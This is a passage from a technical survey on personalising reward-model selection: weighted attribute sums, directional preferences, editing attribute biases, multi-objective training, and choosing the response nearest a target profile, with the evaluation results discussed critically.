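They set each λᵢ so that the adjusted output has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 rated. The final score therefore penalizes verbosity. If the gating layer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and correctness 0.3, and their λ values are 0.5 and 0.4, the net weight on verbosity is −(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4), or −0.47. The penalty's size depends on the correlations in UltraFeedback and on the prompt, not on how long an answer the user wants.

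ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. A Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, and a 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 89.3. ArmoRM's largest gains over the Bradley-Terry model were on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). The two models differ in training data, outputs, gating layer and verbosity penalty, so these scores can't show which of those differences helped.

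RewardBench also treats one response in each pair as better for everyone, so it doesn't measure steerability. ArmoRM's gating layer reads only the prompt, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights. To steer ArmoRM, someone has to bypass the gating layer and weight the outputs directly. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) does this by mixing pairs of ArmoRM's outputs to create training preferences.

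Anyone who uses ArmoRM with soft best-of-n also needs to check the scale of its scores. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of how reward models work internally, reported an average score gap between paired responses of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for Skywork-Reward, a single-output model. At a temperature of 1, the better of two candidates has a 52.5% chance of being selected if the gap is 0.10 and a 98% chance if the gap is 4.

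### A preference as a direction

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which candidate wins, so only the proportions between the weights matter. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, use this fact in a method called directional preference alignment. They plot responses in a space with one axis per attribute and represent a user's preference as a direction in that space. The direction is a unit vector v, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1, and the score is

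R = v₁·a₁ + v₂·a₂ + … + vₖ·aₖ

Their example is v = (0.8, −0.6), which rewards helpfulness and penalises verbosity. The four candidates above then score 0.18, 0.26, 0.58 and −0.06, so C wins. If v is rotated through a full circle, A wins for 36% of the directions, C for 34% and D for 30%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues use this score to train a language model, not to choose answers for users. They trained a reward model with ten outputs on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. In a typical round, they drew five directions for each prompt. For each direction, they sampled 16 responses and kept the one with the highest R. They then fine-tuned the language model to write that response when given the prompt and direction. After four rounds, a user can put a direction in the model's instructions and get a suitable answer from a single sample.

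Training used only directions from (1, 0), which rewards helpfulness alone, to (0.71, −0.71), which penalises verbosity as strongly as it rewards helpfulness. The researchers saw no need to reward verbosity, because rewarding helpfulness already tends to make answers longer.

On validation prompts, the trained model achieved better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than three alternatives, but the same reward model that selected its training data also scored its responses. The results were less favourable on AlpacaEval 2.0, an independent test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers. The model beat SteerLM, a method that asks for specific attribute values, but was only competitive with a model trained by a standard method that offers no such control. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences may differ from those of their reward model.

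They also favour directions over specific values because the requested values may be impossible to achieve together. For example, a user might ask SteerLM for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. If no such summary can be written, the model's behaviour is unpredictable. A direction avoids this problem because some response always scores highest along it. The drawback is that a direction can specify less verbosity but not an amount, such as 200 words.

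Wang, Lin and colleagues defend the weighted sum by pointing out that different directions together cover much of the range of best available trade-offs. This argument is stronger for training than for selection, because training optimises averages. A language model that writes answers like A half the time and like C the other half has an average verbosity of 0.5, midway between them, but each reader receives one answer with a verbosity of either 0.9 or 0.1.

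### Editing the attributes in an existing score

ArmoRM and directional preference alignment both need ratings for each attribute. BiasReducer, a method from September 2026, starts with an ordinary single-output reward model and changes how far named attributes move its score. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the final layer, which calculates

score = w·h + b

where h is the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant.

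The method first trains a small encoder to read seven attributes from h: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or deferring to the user. For length, the encoder learns from differences in word count and from rewrites that deliberately lengthen or shorten a response. The method then calculates C, the covariance between h and the encoder's reading of the attribute. C is the direction in which the internal state tends to shift as the attribute increases. The edited weights are

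w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

Multiplying both sides by C gives w′·C = (1 − λ)·(w·C). Since w·C is the covariance between the score and the attribute, λ controls how much of that covariance remains. All of it remains at λ = 0, half at 0.5, and none at 1. Above 1 the covariance changes sign, so a score that used to rise with length now falls with it.

For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two percentage points. For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by their effect on the scores and apply up to four edits. This step uses the new responses but doesn't require preference labels for them.

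The table gives average accuracy across five reward models:

| Benchmark | Original | After editing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. A program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The gain therefore shows that the edits reduced the reward models' preference for long, heavily formatted answers, but not that the models became better at judging quality.

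When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, against an edited reward model, its answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 when they used the unedited one. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the answers' quality at 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 for the unedited reward model. A second language model also wrote shorter answers, with no real change in quality. Best-of-n with 16 to 256 candidates also produced less verbose answers of comparable quality.

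In principle, a user could set λ to express a preference about length, although Liu and colleagues use it only to remove bias. The geometric limit would still apply. With a single edit, the new score is the old score minus a multiple of C·h. This is a weighted sum of two quantities, so a candidate that is middling on both could again be impossible to select.

### How MODPO builds the weights into training

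Weights are most useful when attributes can vary independently, but often they can't. In BiasReducer, the encoder's estimate of an attribute correlates with a direct measurement at only 0.55 on average, so an edit meant for one attribute may affect others. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) asked in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* whether developers can tell in advance which attributes conflict and therefore need an adjustable weight.

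They tested this with a training method called multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced. MODPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise preferences without a separate reward model. DPO relies on a mathematical result about a language model π that maximises a reward R while staying close to a reference model π_ref. The reward can be calculated from the two models' probabilities:

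R(x, y) = β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + f(x)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model close to the reference. As in an ordinary reward model, the prompt's offset f(x) cancels in comparisons.

MODPO uses a weighted sum as the reward, R = w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂, where r₁ might be helpfulness and r₂ correctness. The training pairs record which response people found more helpful, so they depend on the gap in r₁. Rearranging the sum gives

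gap in r₁ = [gap in R − (1 − w) · gap in r₂] / w

The language model's own probabilities supply the gap in R, which is βd, where d is the chosen response's log[π/π_ref] minus the rejected one's. An ordinary reward model supplies the gap in r₂, called the margin m. Putting both into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

loss = −log σ([βd − (1 − w)·m] / w)

Suppose w = 0.5 and the more helpful response also scores 1 point higher on correctness, so m = 1. The expression inside σ is then 2βd − 1, so βd must reach 0.5 before the predicted preference reaches 50%. Training therefore pushes harder towards a response that is better on both attributes. If the more helpful response is less correct, m is negative and the push is weaker.

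Each value of w requires its own training run. Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matches or outperforms earlier methods and uses a third of the computation that reinforcement learning needs on the same weighted sum. Their comparison included best-of-n with a weighted sum.

### Predicting which attributes conflict

Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other attributes. Four came from the original HelpSteer dataset, where people rated the responses, and three came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. They trained verbosity in both directions, once to increase it and once to reduce it. For each pairing they calculated two predictors before any MODPO training:

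- The conflict rate is the share of response pairs in which the two attributes favour different responses. It leaves out pairs that tie on either attribute.
- The correlation comes from the reference model, which wrote one response to each of 400 prompts. ArmoRM scored every response on both attributes.

They then trained models at several weights and checked whether both attributes improved on the reference model, again according to ArmoRM.

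| Second attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: more verbosity | −0.16 | 22.6% | Only w = 0.9 |
| HelpSteer: less verbosity | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
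| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

On HelpSteer, the predictors worked fairly well. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, so Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that a control for trading them off would offer a false choice. Reducing verbosity did involve a trade-off. At w = 0.1, answers shrank from 202 words to 41 and helpfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.57, while at w = 0.8 helpfulness rose to 0.70 but the verbosity score rose too. This evidence is limited to four attributes, two of which closely track helpfulness. The complexity result is also less clear than the table suggests. Average helpfulness rose slightly at all five weights, so the count of two probably reflects statistical uncertainty.

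The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness depends on which responses are scored and whether people or a model scores them. It is −0.16 in ArmoRM's scores of the reference model's answers, but +0.26 in HelpSteer's human ratings. The conflict rate is more relevant than the correlation for choosing among candidates, because it compares responses to the same prompt, whereas the correlation compares responses to different prompts. The conflict rate of 2.7% between correctness and helpfulness means that selecting for one would rarely give a different result from selecting for the other.

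### Length and repetition on UltraFeedback

Both predictors failed on UltraFeedback. The high correlations and moderate conflict rates suggested that both attributes could improve together, but every trained model scored worse than the reference model on the second attribute. Truthfulness, for example, fell from 0.60 to between 0.42 and 0.51.

The trained models' answers were also long and repetitive. The reference model averaged 234 words, while some of the trained models averaged more than 900, and over 95% of their answers repeated a sequence of four words. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers from the same models with settings that discourage repetition, average length on UltraFeedback fell by 59% and both attribute scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. On HelpSteer, length fell by 49%, but the scores barely changed.

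When repetition was controlled, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following all improved at every weight over a reference model with the same settings, as expected from the predictors. Truthfulness still fell, from 0.60 to between 0.54 and 0.57. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text rather than from the attributes themselves.

The experiment can't fully separate the causes, because the new settings changed the content of the answers as well as their length. ArmoRM scored both versions, and it may penalise repetition more than people would, or the new answers may really be better. ArmoRM's training data also included both datasets, so settling the question would require an independent judge.

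### Reusing and merging trained models

When a user changes the weights, best-of-n can rank the same candidates again, but MODPO normally requires training another model. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways to avoid this extra training, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the attributes. One used the existing model with the closest weight, from a set of either six models or three. The other averaged the trained parameters of the two models with the closest weights in the set of six.

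The table shows how far each method's average scores were from those of a model trained directly at the target weight. Smaller gaps are better.

| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Across the full weight range, the helpfulness score changed by about 11 points and the harmlessness score by about 16, so the gaps between merged and directly trained models are roughly a tenth of those changes. Merging came closer to direct training overall, but neither method matched it reliably. A merged model's scores always fell between those of its two neighbours, so merging couldn't match a directly trained model whose scores fell outside that interval.

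This happened at w = 0.9, where the directly trained model scored 4.75 on helpfulness, while the models trained at 0.8 and 1.0 scored 5.80 and 8.48. Giving helpfulness more weight should not lower its score, so the dip may be random variation between training runs. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model with only one random seed, so they couldn't measure that variation, which could be as large as the gaps in the table.

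## Selecting the response closest to a target profile

The distance rule returns the candidate whose attributes lie nearest to the target profile. A reward model or a language model first estimates each candidate's attributes on a scale from 0 to 1. The selector then calculates the Euclidean distance between the estimates a and the target t:

distance = √[(a₁ − t₁)² + … + (aₖ − tₖ)²]

The sum skips any attribute the user leaves open. In the previous section's example with four candidates, no weights could select B, the helpful answer of medium length. A user who wants that kind of answer can set the target at helpfulness 0.8 and verbosity 0.5. B is then 0.10 away, and the next nearest candidate, C, is 0.40 away.

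### Why a middle value can win

Minimising the distance is the same as maximising the negative of its square, which expands to

−‖a − t‖² = 2t·a − ‖a‖² − ‖t‖²

Here ‖a‖² is the sum of a candidate's squared attribute values. The last term depends only on the target, so it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the choice. What remains is a weighted sum with weights 2t, minus a penalty on large attribute values. For the target (0.8, 0.5) the weights are 1.6 and 1.0:

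| Candidate | Weighted sum | Penalty | Sum minus penalty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.34 | 1.62 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| B | 1.62 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.38 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum alone would select response A, which scores highest on both attributes, but A also has the largest penalty. Each attribute contributes 2ta − a², where a is the response's score and t is the target. This contribution rises until a reaches t, then falls. With a verbosity target of 0.5, it is 0.09 at verbosity 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 at 0.9.

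Comparing two candidates at a time shows how this differs from fixed weights. Let m be the midpoint between candidates a and b. The distance rule prefers a when

(t − m)·(a − b) > 0

so it acts as a weighted sum whose weights are t − m. Against C, the midpoint's verbosity is 0.3, so B's extra verbosity counts in its favour with a weight of 0.2. Against A, the midpoint's verbosity is 0.7 and the weight is −0.2, so A's extra verbosity counts against it. The target and the batch determine these weights, so the user doesn't have to set them.

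This rule can select any candidate, because a target that matches the candidate's attribute scores exactly is at distance zero from it. The squared-distance penalty adds ‖a‖² as another attribute with a fixed weight of −1. With this attribute plotted as an extra axis, the candidates lie on a bowl-shaped surface, so each one is a corner of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

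*PAL* (2024), which learns the target point from data, measures squared distance, but the version of it in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses the dot product of the response's vector and the target's. This omits the penalty and brings back the earlier problem, so it would select A again from the four candidates. The two scores are guaranteed to rank responses the same way only if all the response vectors have the same length, which makes the penalty constant.

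The distance rule penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. With a helpfulness target of 0.8, an answer at 1.0 does no better than one at 0.6. A target of 1 therefore suits attributes where more is always better, while middle values suit attributes such as length.

The HelpSteer2 annotation guidelines contain a good example with all five attributes. The prompt quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks for a yes or no on whether it contains religious comments. One response is "No", and the other gives the same answer in a full sentence. Wang and colleagues rate them 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 and 3, 4, 4, 1, 2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, their distances to two profiles are:

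| Target profile | "No" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, simplest and shortest (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.61 |
| High quality, medium complexity and length (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The weighted sum that the HelpSteer2 team used to rank sampled responses scores "No" higher regardless of what the reader wants. The distance rule instead selects the full sentence for the second profile, even though annotators rated it slightly less helpful.

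### Two datasets with known attributes

Adams and colleagues tested the distance rule on questions whose possible responses already had human labels for every attribute. For any target, the correct choice is the response whose labels lie closest to it. Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which a method picks that response, excluding ties.

The first dataset adapts *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), which pairs questions from the forum AskReddit with chatbot replies. Three annotators independently wrote a rule of thumb about each reply, such as "It's good to talk to your spouse about problems." They also marked whether the reply agreed with the rule and which of six moral foundations the rule concerned: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

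Adams and colleagues turned these annotations into a score for each foundation. For care, for example, a reply gets +1 if it agrees with a rule about care, −1 if it disagrees with one, and 0 if the rule isn't about care or the reply takes no side. The researchers add the three annotators' values to get a total from −3 to 3, then rescale it to between 0 and 1, so one agreement and two zeros become 0.67. With seven possible scores on each of six foundations, there are 7⁶, or 117,649, possible targets.

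These labels depend on which rules the annotators wrote. A kind reply gets a neutral 0.5 for care if all three wrote about fairness, or if one rule about care counts for it and another against it.

HelpSteer2 needed much less adaptation, since its ratings already give the 3,125 profiles described earlier. The researchers evaluated on 336 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus and 500 from HelpSteer2, chosen to include even rare attribute values. They drew worked examples from separate sets of 296 and 500, respectively.

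### Scoring the responses side by side

Few-shot comparative regression, the researchers' own method, uses an ordinary language model to estimate the attributes. "Few-shot" means that the prompt includes a few solved examples, and "comparative" means that the model sees all the responses together. The method has four steps:

1. For each attribute, a prompt gives the model a definition, the question and all the responses.
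2. The prompt also includes five solved examples on similar questions, which between them cover every level of the attribute.
3. The model writes one sentence of reasoning for each response and then a score from 0 to 100.
4. The program rescales the scores, calculates each response's distance to the target and returns the nearest.

For the moral questions, the reasoning in the solved examples came from the annotators' rules of thumb. HelpSteer2 has no such text, so a language model wrote a reason to fit each known rating. The researchers ran the method both with greedy decoding, which takes the model's most probable output once, and with sampling, which averages the scores from five runs with some randomness.

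Two of the comparison methods used the target. One described it in the prompt and had the language model choose a response directly. The other used Kaleido, a 3-billion-parameter model that estimates how likely a statement is to support, oppose or be neutral towards a value. The researchers counted support as 1 and neutrality as 0.5, then applied the same distance rule. Two baselines ignored the target: a language model that picked the response it judged best, and ordinary reward models built on Llama 3B and Mistral 7B.

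The researchers tested the prompt-based method on a sample of targets, because each target needs a new prompt and testing them all would have taken too long. They drew 10 random targets for each possible number of attributes, which gave 60 for the Moral Integrity Corpus and 50 for HelpSteer2. The table shows average accuracy on these targets, with five runs per question. Random choice would score 50%.

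| Dataset | Language model | Target described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 70 billion | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Comparative regression did better in all four settings, but with the small model it still picked the wrong response about 41% of the time. Using the large model helped a lot on HelpSteer2 but hardly at all on the moral questions. The moral labels are arbitrary, which may explain this, since a better model can't predict which rules three annotators will think of.

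Both methods did worse as targets included more attributes. With all five HelpSteer2 attributes in the target, choosing directly from a description fell to chance, while comparative regression stayed above it. Kaleido was only slightly better than chance for any number of attributes.

### How much each part of the method adds

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Adams and colleagues removed the solved examples and then the side-by-side comparison. These figures cover every possible target and use greedy decoding:

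| Dataset and model | One response at a time, no examples | Side by side, no examples | Side by side, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus, Llama 3B | 53.1% | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 55.8% | 56.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 53.3% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 55.1% | 55.3% | 56.0% |

Each part adds between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points. The researchers argue that differences between their methods are statistically significant because the standard error across all targets is below 0.1 points. That calculation treats the targets as independent, but they all reuse the same 500 questions and predicted scores. The true uncertainty could be much larger, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise.

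Adding solved examples to the prompt-based method changed its accuracy by between −2.6 and +0.3 points, so examples alone don't explain the advantage of comparative regression.

The small Llama model's accuracy on HelpSteer2 is 55.2% in this table and 59.0% in the earlier one. Averaging five runs probably accounts for some of the difference, but the targets differ too. The full set contains only five-attribute targets, while the sampled set also includes easier ones with one or two attributes.

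The method is slow. On HelpSteer2 with the small Llama model, it took 138 seconds per question with greedy decoding and 380 seconds with five runs, compared with 9 seconds for the prompt-based method of choosing from a description and 0.2 seconds for a reward model. It can reuse its scores for new targets, so it takes less total time than the prompt-based method once about 15 profiles share the same candidates. A reward model with one output per attribute, like the one trained on HelpSteer2, could supply the estimates in a single fast pass, but Adams and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

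### What chance accuracy means here

Ordinary reward models did about as well as random choice on average across targets. The design of the test nearly guarantees this result, so it is little evidence that they are poor judges.

For every target t, the full set also contains 1 − t, which changes a requested value of 0.75 to 0.25. Suppose annotators rated one response 4 on every attribute and the other 0. The correct response for 1 − t is then always the one that is wrong for t, so a method that ignores the target scores exactly 50%.

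Other pairs give different results. Suppose one response has 4 for both helpfulness and correctness, the other has 2 for both, and they match on everything else. The better response is closer to the target only if the two requested ratings add up to more than 6. This happens in 3 of the 25 possible combinations, and another 3 are ties. Excluding ties, always choosing the better response is therefore right 14% of the time, and always choosing the other is right 86% of the time. These percentages reverse for a pair rated 2 and 0, so the effects tend to cancel over many pairs.

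The two extreme targets are more informative. When one response has higher ratings than the other on every attribute, it is right for the all-high target and wrong for the all-low one, so a method that ignores the target gets one of them right. Adams and colleagues found that on HelpSteer2 the reward models were much more accurate for the all-high target than for the all-low one. The language models that picked the best response showed a smaller gap in the same direction. A language model struggled with the all-low target even when its prompt described that target. Comparative regression and Kaleido were about equally accurate on both, which supports the researchers' argument that a model's own preferences do less damage when a formula makes the final choice.

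HelpSteer2 can't be used to test the main advantage of the distance rule, because it has only two responses to each prompt. When there are only two candidates, both are corners, so each can be selected by some set of weights. A test of middle values would need more candidates, as best-of-n normally has.

### Profiles that few people would request

Failing to satisfy the all-low target is not a serious fault in a reward model. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, correctness 0 means that everything in the response is false or irrelevant, and coherence 0 means that no one can understand it. Complexity 0 means language a child could follow, and verbosity 0 means the shortest possible answer, both of which people often want. The all-low profile combines these scores, which nearly contradict each other, because a response can't be both incomprehensible and clear to a child.

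The all-high profile is also unusual because it describes a long answer in an expert's vocabulary. The reward models probably lean towards it more because they score correct, helpful answers highly than because they score long, technical ones highly. Wang and colleagues' own profile has middle values for complexity and verbosity, and it replaced an earlier one that set both to 4. The middle values gave better results with HelpSteer2's longer, more complex responses.

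Of the 3,125 profiles, only 25 have the highest rating for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. If a rating of 3 is also acceptable, the number rises to 200, or 6.4%. Average accuracy over all profiles therefore mostly measures how well a method handles requests for answers that are partly wrong, unhelpful or confusing. It fairly tests whether a method can follow arbitrary targets, but it is a weak guide to how well the method would serve users.

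Accuracy also doesn't distinguish near misses from serious mistakes. Choosing a response at distance 0.51 from the target when the other was at 0.50 counts as a complete failure, although the user might not notice the difference. A useful second measure would be how much farther the chosen response is from the target than the closest one, on average.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking steering results against independent human evidence about the target. The HelpSteer2 ratings are such evidence for the responses' attributes. But the targets came from a grid, not people, so the results can't show whether someone who asked for a profile would like the selected response. Adams and colleagues suggest user studies as a next step.

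### Attributes that count twice

The plain distance rule gives every attribute equal weight. Suppose a user wants correctness 1 and verbosity 0. Response X has correctness 0.75 and verbosity 0.25, and Y has correctness 1 and verbosity 0.4. The squared distances are 0.125 for X and 0.16 for Y, so the rule selects X. Equal weighting is a problem when two attributes measure nearly the same thing.

Now the user adds "helpful" to the request, and each response's helpfulness equals its correctness. X's squared distance rises to 0.1875 while Y's stays at 0.16, so the user now receives Y, the longer answer, even though the addition provides no new information about either response and barely changes the request.

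Helpfulness and correctness are almost the same attribute in HelpSteer2, and together they account for 69% of the average squared distance between two randomly chosen responses. So differences in quality tend to outweigh differences in length and complexity, even though the formula weights all five attributes equally.

The simplest remedy is to drop one of the two attributes or give each a smaller weight:

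weighted squared distance = w₁(a₁ − t₁)² + … + wₖ(aₖ − tₖ)²

These weights control how much missing the target on each attribute matters, unlike the weights in a weighted sum. The best value for each attribute is still its target. Adams and colleagues leave weighted distances to future work.

Another option is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that adjusts for correlations between attributes. When helpfulness and correctness rise together, it counts the rise about once instead of twice. However, it also magnifies differences between the two. If their correlation is 0.94 and their spread is equal, a squared deviation in which they move apart counts about 32 times as much as an equally large one in which they move together. Much of the small gap between them may be rating error, so this weighting could make selection worse.

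The choice of scale also implicitly weights the attributes. Adams and colleagues rescale by the limits of the rating scale, which leaves coherence with little influence. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, instead rescale each attribute so that the middle 95% of their source texts spans 0 to 1, which gives the attributes more similar influence.

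### When the estimates are wrong

The distance rule can select the wrong response if the attribute estimates are inaccurate, and no later step corrects the error. In the four-candidate example, if the model overestimated C's verbosity by a little more than 0.3, C would appear closer to the target than B and the reader would get a very short answer.

As with best-of-n, larger batches can make the problem worse, here by including more candidates that appear to match the target only by mistake. Suppose the candidates' true values for one attribute follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the estimates add independent errors with standard deviation s. Among candidates whose estimate equals the target, the average true value is

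μ + (t − μ) · σ² / (σ² + s²)

If μ is 0.5, and σ and s are both 0.19, the response selected for a target of 0.9 has an average true value of 0.7. More samples will produce a candidate with an estimate closer to 0.9, but its true value will still average about 0.7. A target of 0.5 has no such bias, so the bias is largest for people whose targets are far from the average.

In principle, a reward model trained on squared error avoids this bias, because its best prediction is the average true value given its input. But its predictions cluster around the mean, so few candidates appear to reach an unusual target.

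SteerLM 2.0, a method by Wang and colleagues for training a language model to match requested attributes, accounts for uncertainty in the predicted ratings. It turns each predicted rating r, rescaled to between 0 and 1, into a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). At r = 0.5, this has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 0.4 of a rating point. The method calculates the probability that a response has exactly the requested rating, and trains the language model to write responses in proportion to that probability. A selector could use the same probabilities instead of distances. If the rating errors were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the two approaches would choose the same response.

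Errors in the ratings of different attributes may be correlated. Judges often let their overall impression of a text affect their ratings of its separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. They might then rate a correct, simple answer as more sophisticated than it is, which would make it appear further from a "correct but simple" profile.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in language models that scored student essays. After the influence of overall essay quality was removed, the judges' errors on different traits had an average correlation of 0.26. On the same traits in two sets of essays, the median model showed a smaller halo effect than either human rater. The problem may therefore affect the human labels as well as the models' estimates.

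Scoring one attribute per prompt, as Adams and colleagues do, may help reduce halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements for its main results for this reason, citing earlier evidence of halo effects in people and related effects in language models.

### Selection with exact measurements

Chang and colleagues avoided estimation error by choosing attributes that a program can calculate, namely reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. Language models had to rewrite a text to match a target, such as "slightly longer and much less formal". The researchers used the distance to the target to measure each model's error and to select the best of n attempts. Their results therefore show how well the distance rule can work when the attribute measurements contain no error.

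The error has two parts. Miscalibration is how far the text overshoots or falls short in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects, as the movement at right angles to the request divided by the total movement. Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty 0.6 with formality unchanged. A rewrite at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.22 from the target. It falls short on difficulty by 0.1 out of 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.33. It also shifts formality by 0.2 out of a total movement of 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.71.

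Across 2,048 requests, generating four rewrites with a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and choosing the one closest to the target profile gave a median error of 0.404. The best single-attempt result was 0.429, from the much stronger GPT-4.1, and random attribute values would have given 0.770. Each further doubling of the number of rewrites, up to 128, reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

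Some targets were harder to match than others. Difficult texts tend to be formal, though these measures don't require it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a median error of 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions.

Selection did little to remove this imbalance. In a smaller experiment with only these two attributes, the 8-billion-parameter model's average orthogonality was 0.114 higher for requests that moved them in opposite directions. Choosing the rewrite closest to the target from 128 candidates only reduced this gap to 0.103. Training the model with reinforcement learning to minimise the distance to the target reduced it to 0.005.

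## Describing the target to the reward model in words

A distance rule requires a number for every attribute, but many requests don't translate into obvious numbers. "Explain this to someone who knows calculus but no physics" is clear to a person but hard to place on a scale from 0 to 4. If the reward model takes the request as input, the user can state the target in ordinary language, and best-of-n can return the response that scores highest for that request.

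Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, write such a score as S(P, Q, X), where Q is the prompt, X is a response, and P is a principle (a written criterion such as "favour plain language over jargon"). P can also be a description of the user or a rubric, which is a longer list of criteria or a description of what each score means. Because P is an input, one reward model can rank the same two responses in opposite orders for two users.

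### What the added text has to change

Adding text to the input doesn't guarantee that the ranking will respond to it. Any score of this kind splits into three parts:

S(P, Q, X) = g(Q, X) + h(P, Q) + k(P, Q, X)

Here g is the model's default opinion of the response, h is the effect that the added text has on all responses alike, and k is the part that depends on how this response fits this text. In the gap between two responses, h cancels, just as the prompt's offset does in an ordinary reward model:

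gap = [g(Q, X₁) − g(Q, X₂)] + [k(P, Q, X₁) − k(P, Q, X₂)]

The k terms change the selection only if they outweigh the default preference. Suppose a model scores a 400-word answer 1.0 higher than a 60-word one, and the words "keep it brief" reduce that gap by 0.6. The predicted share of people preferring the long answer falls from 73% to 60%, but best-of-n still returns the long answer.

A scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, is normally trained on prompts and responses with no principle attached. Its loss doesn't depend on how it would handle a principle, so training doesn't teach it to use one. To fix this, the training data can include the same pair of responses under different principles with opposite labels. A model that ignores the principle can do no better on such a pair than score both responses equally, which gives an average loss of 0.69. It can only lower that loss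 by using the principle's text.

As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *RM-R1*, a generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and writes its judgement as text. This gives it an advantage in applying a principle, because developers have usually already trained the underlying language model to follow instructions, and a principle is one more instruction. Unlike a reward model that outputs a number in a single pass, it can also work out what the principle requires for a particular question before judging.

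Training data matters as well as architecture. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models to predict whether a response satisfies a stated principle. They used a language model to extract yes-or-no judgements, such as "includes inline comments: no", from written reviews of 40,821 response pairs, along with a supporting passage for each judgement. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had mentioned something close to it, which cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction 89% of the time. The team reports that models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data, and that users can choose the principle when they score a response.

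The yes-or-no format is less suited to requesting a moderate amount of something. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed the 14% of principles that a response only partly fulfilled, because reviewers mean different things by "slightly" and "moderately". However, a principle can specify a range, such as "between 100 and 200 words". A model that applies it correctly gives its highest score to responses in that range, so a written target can specify medium length, which a weighted sum can't do.

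### How R3 scores a response against a rubric

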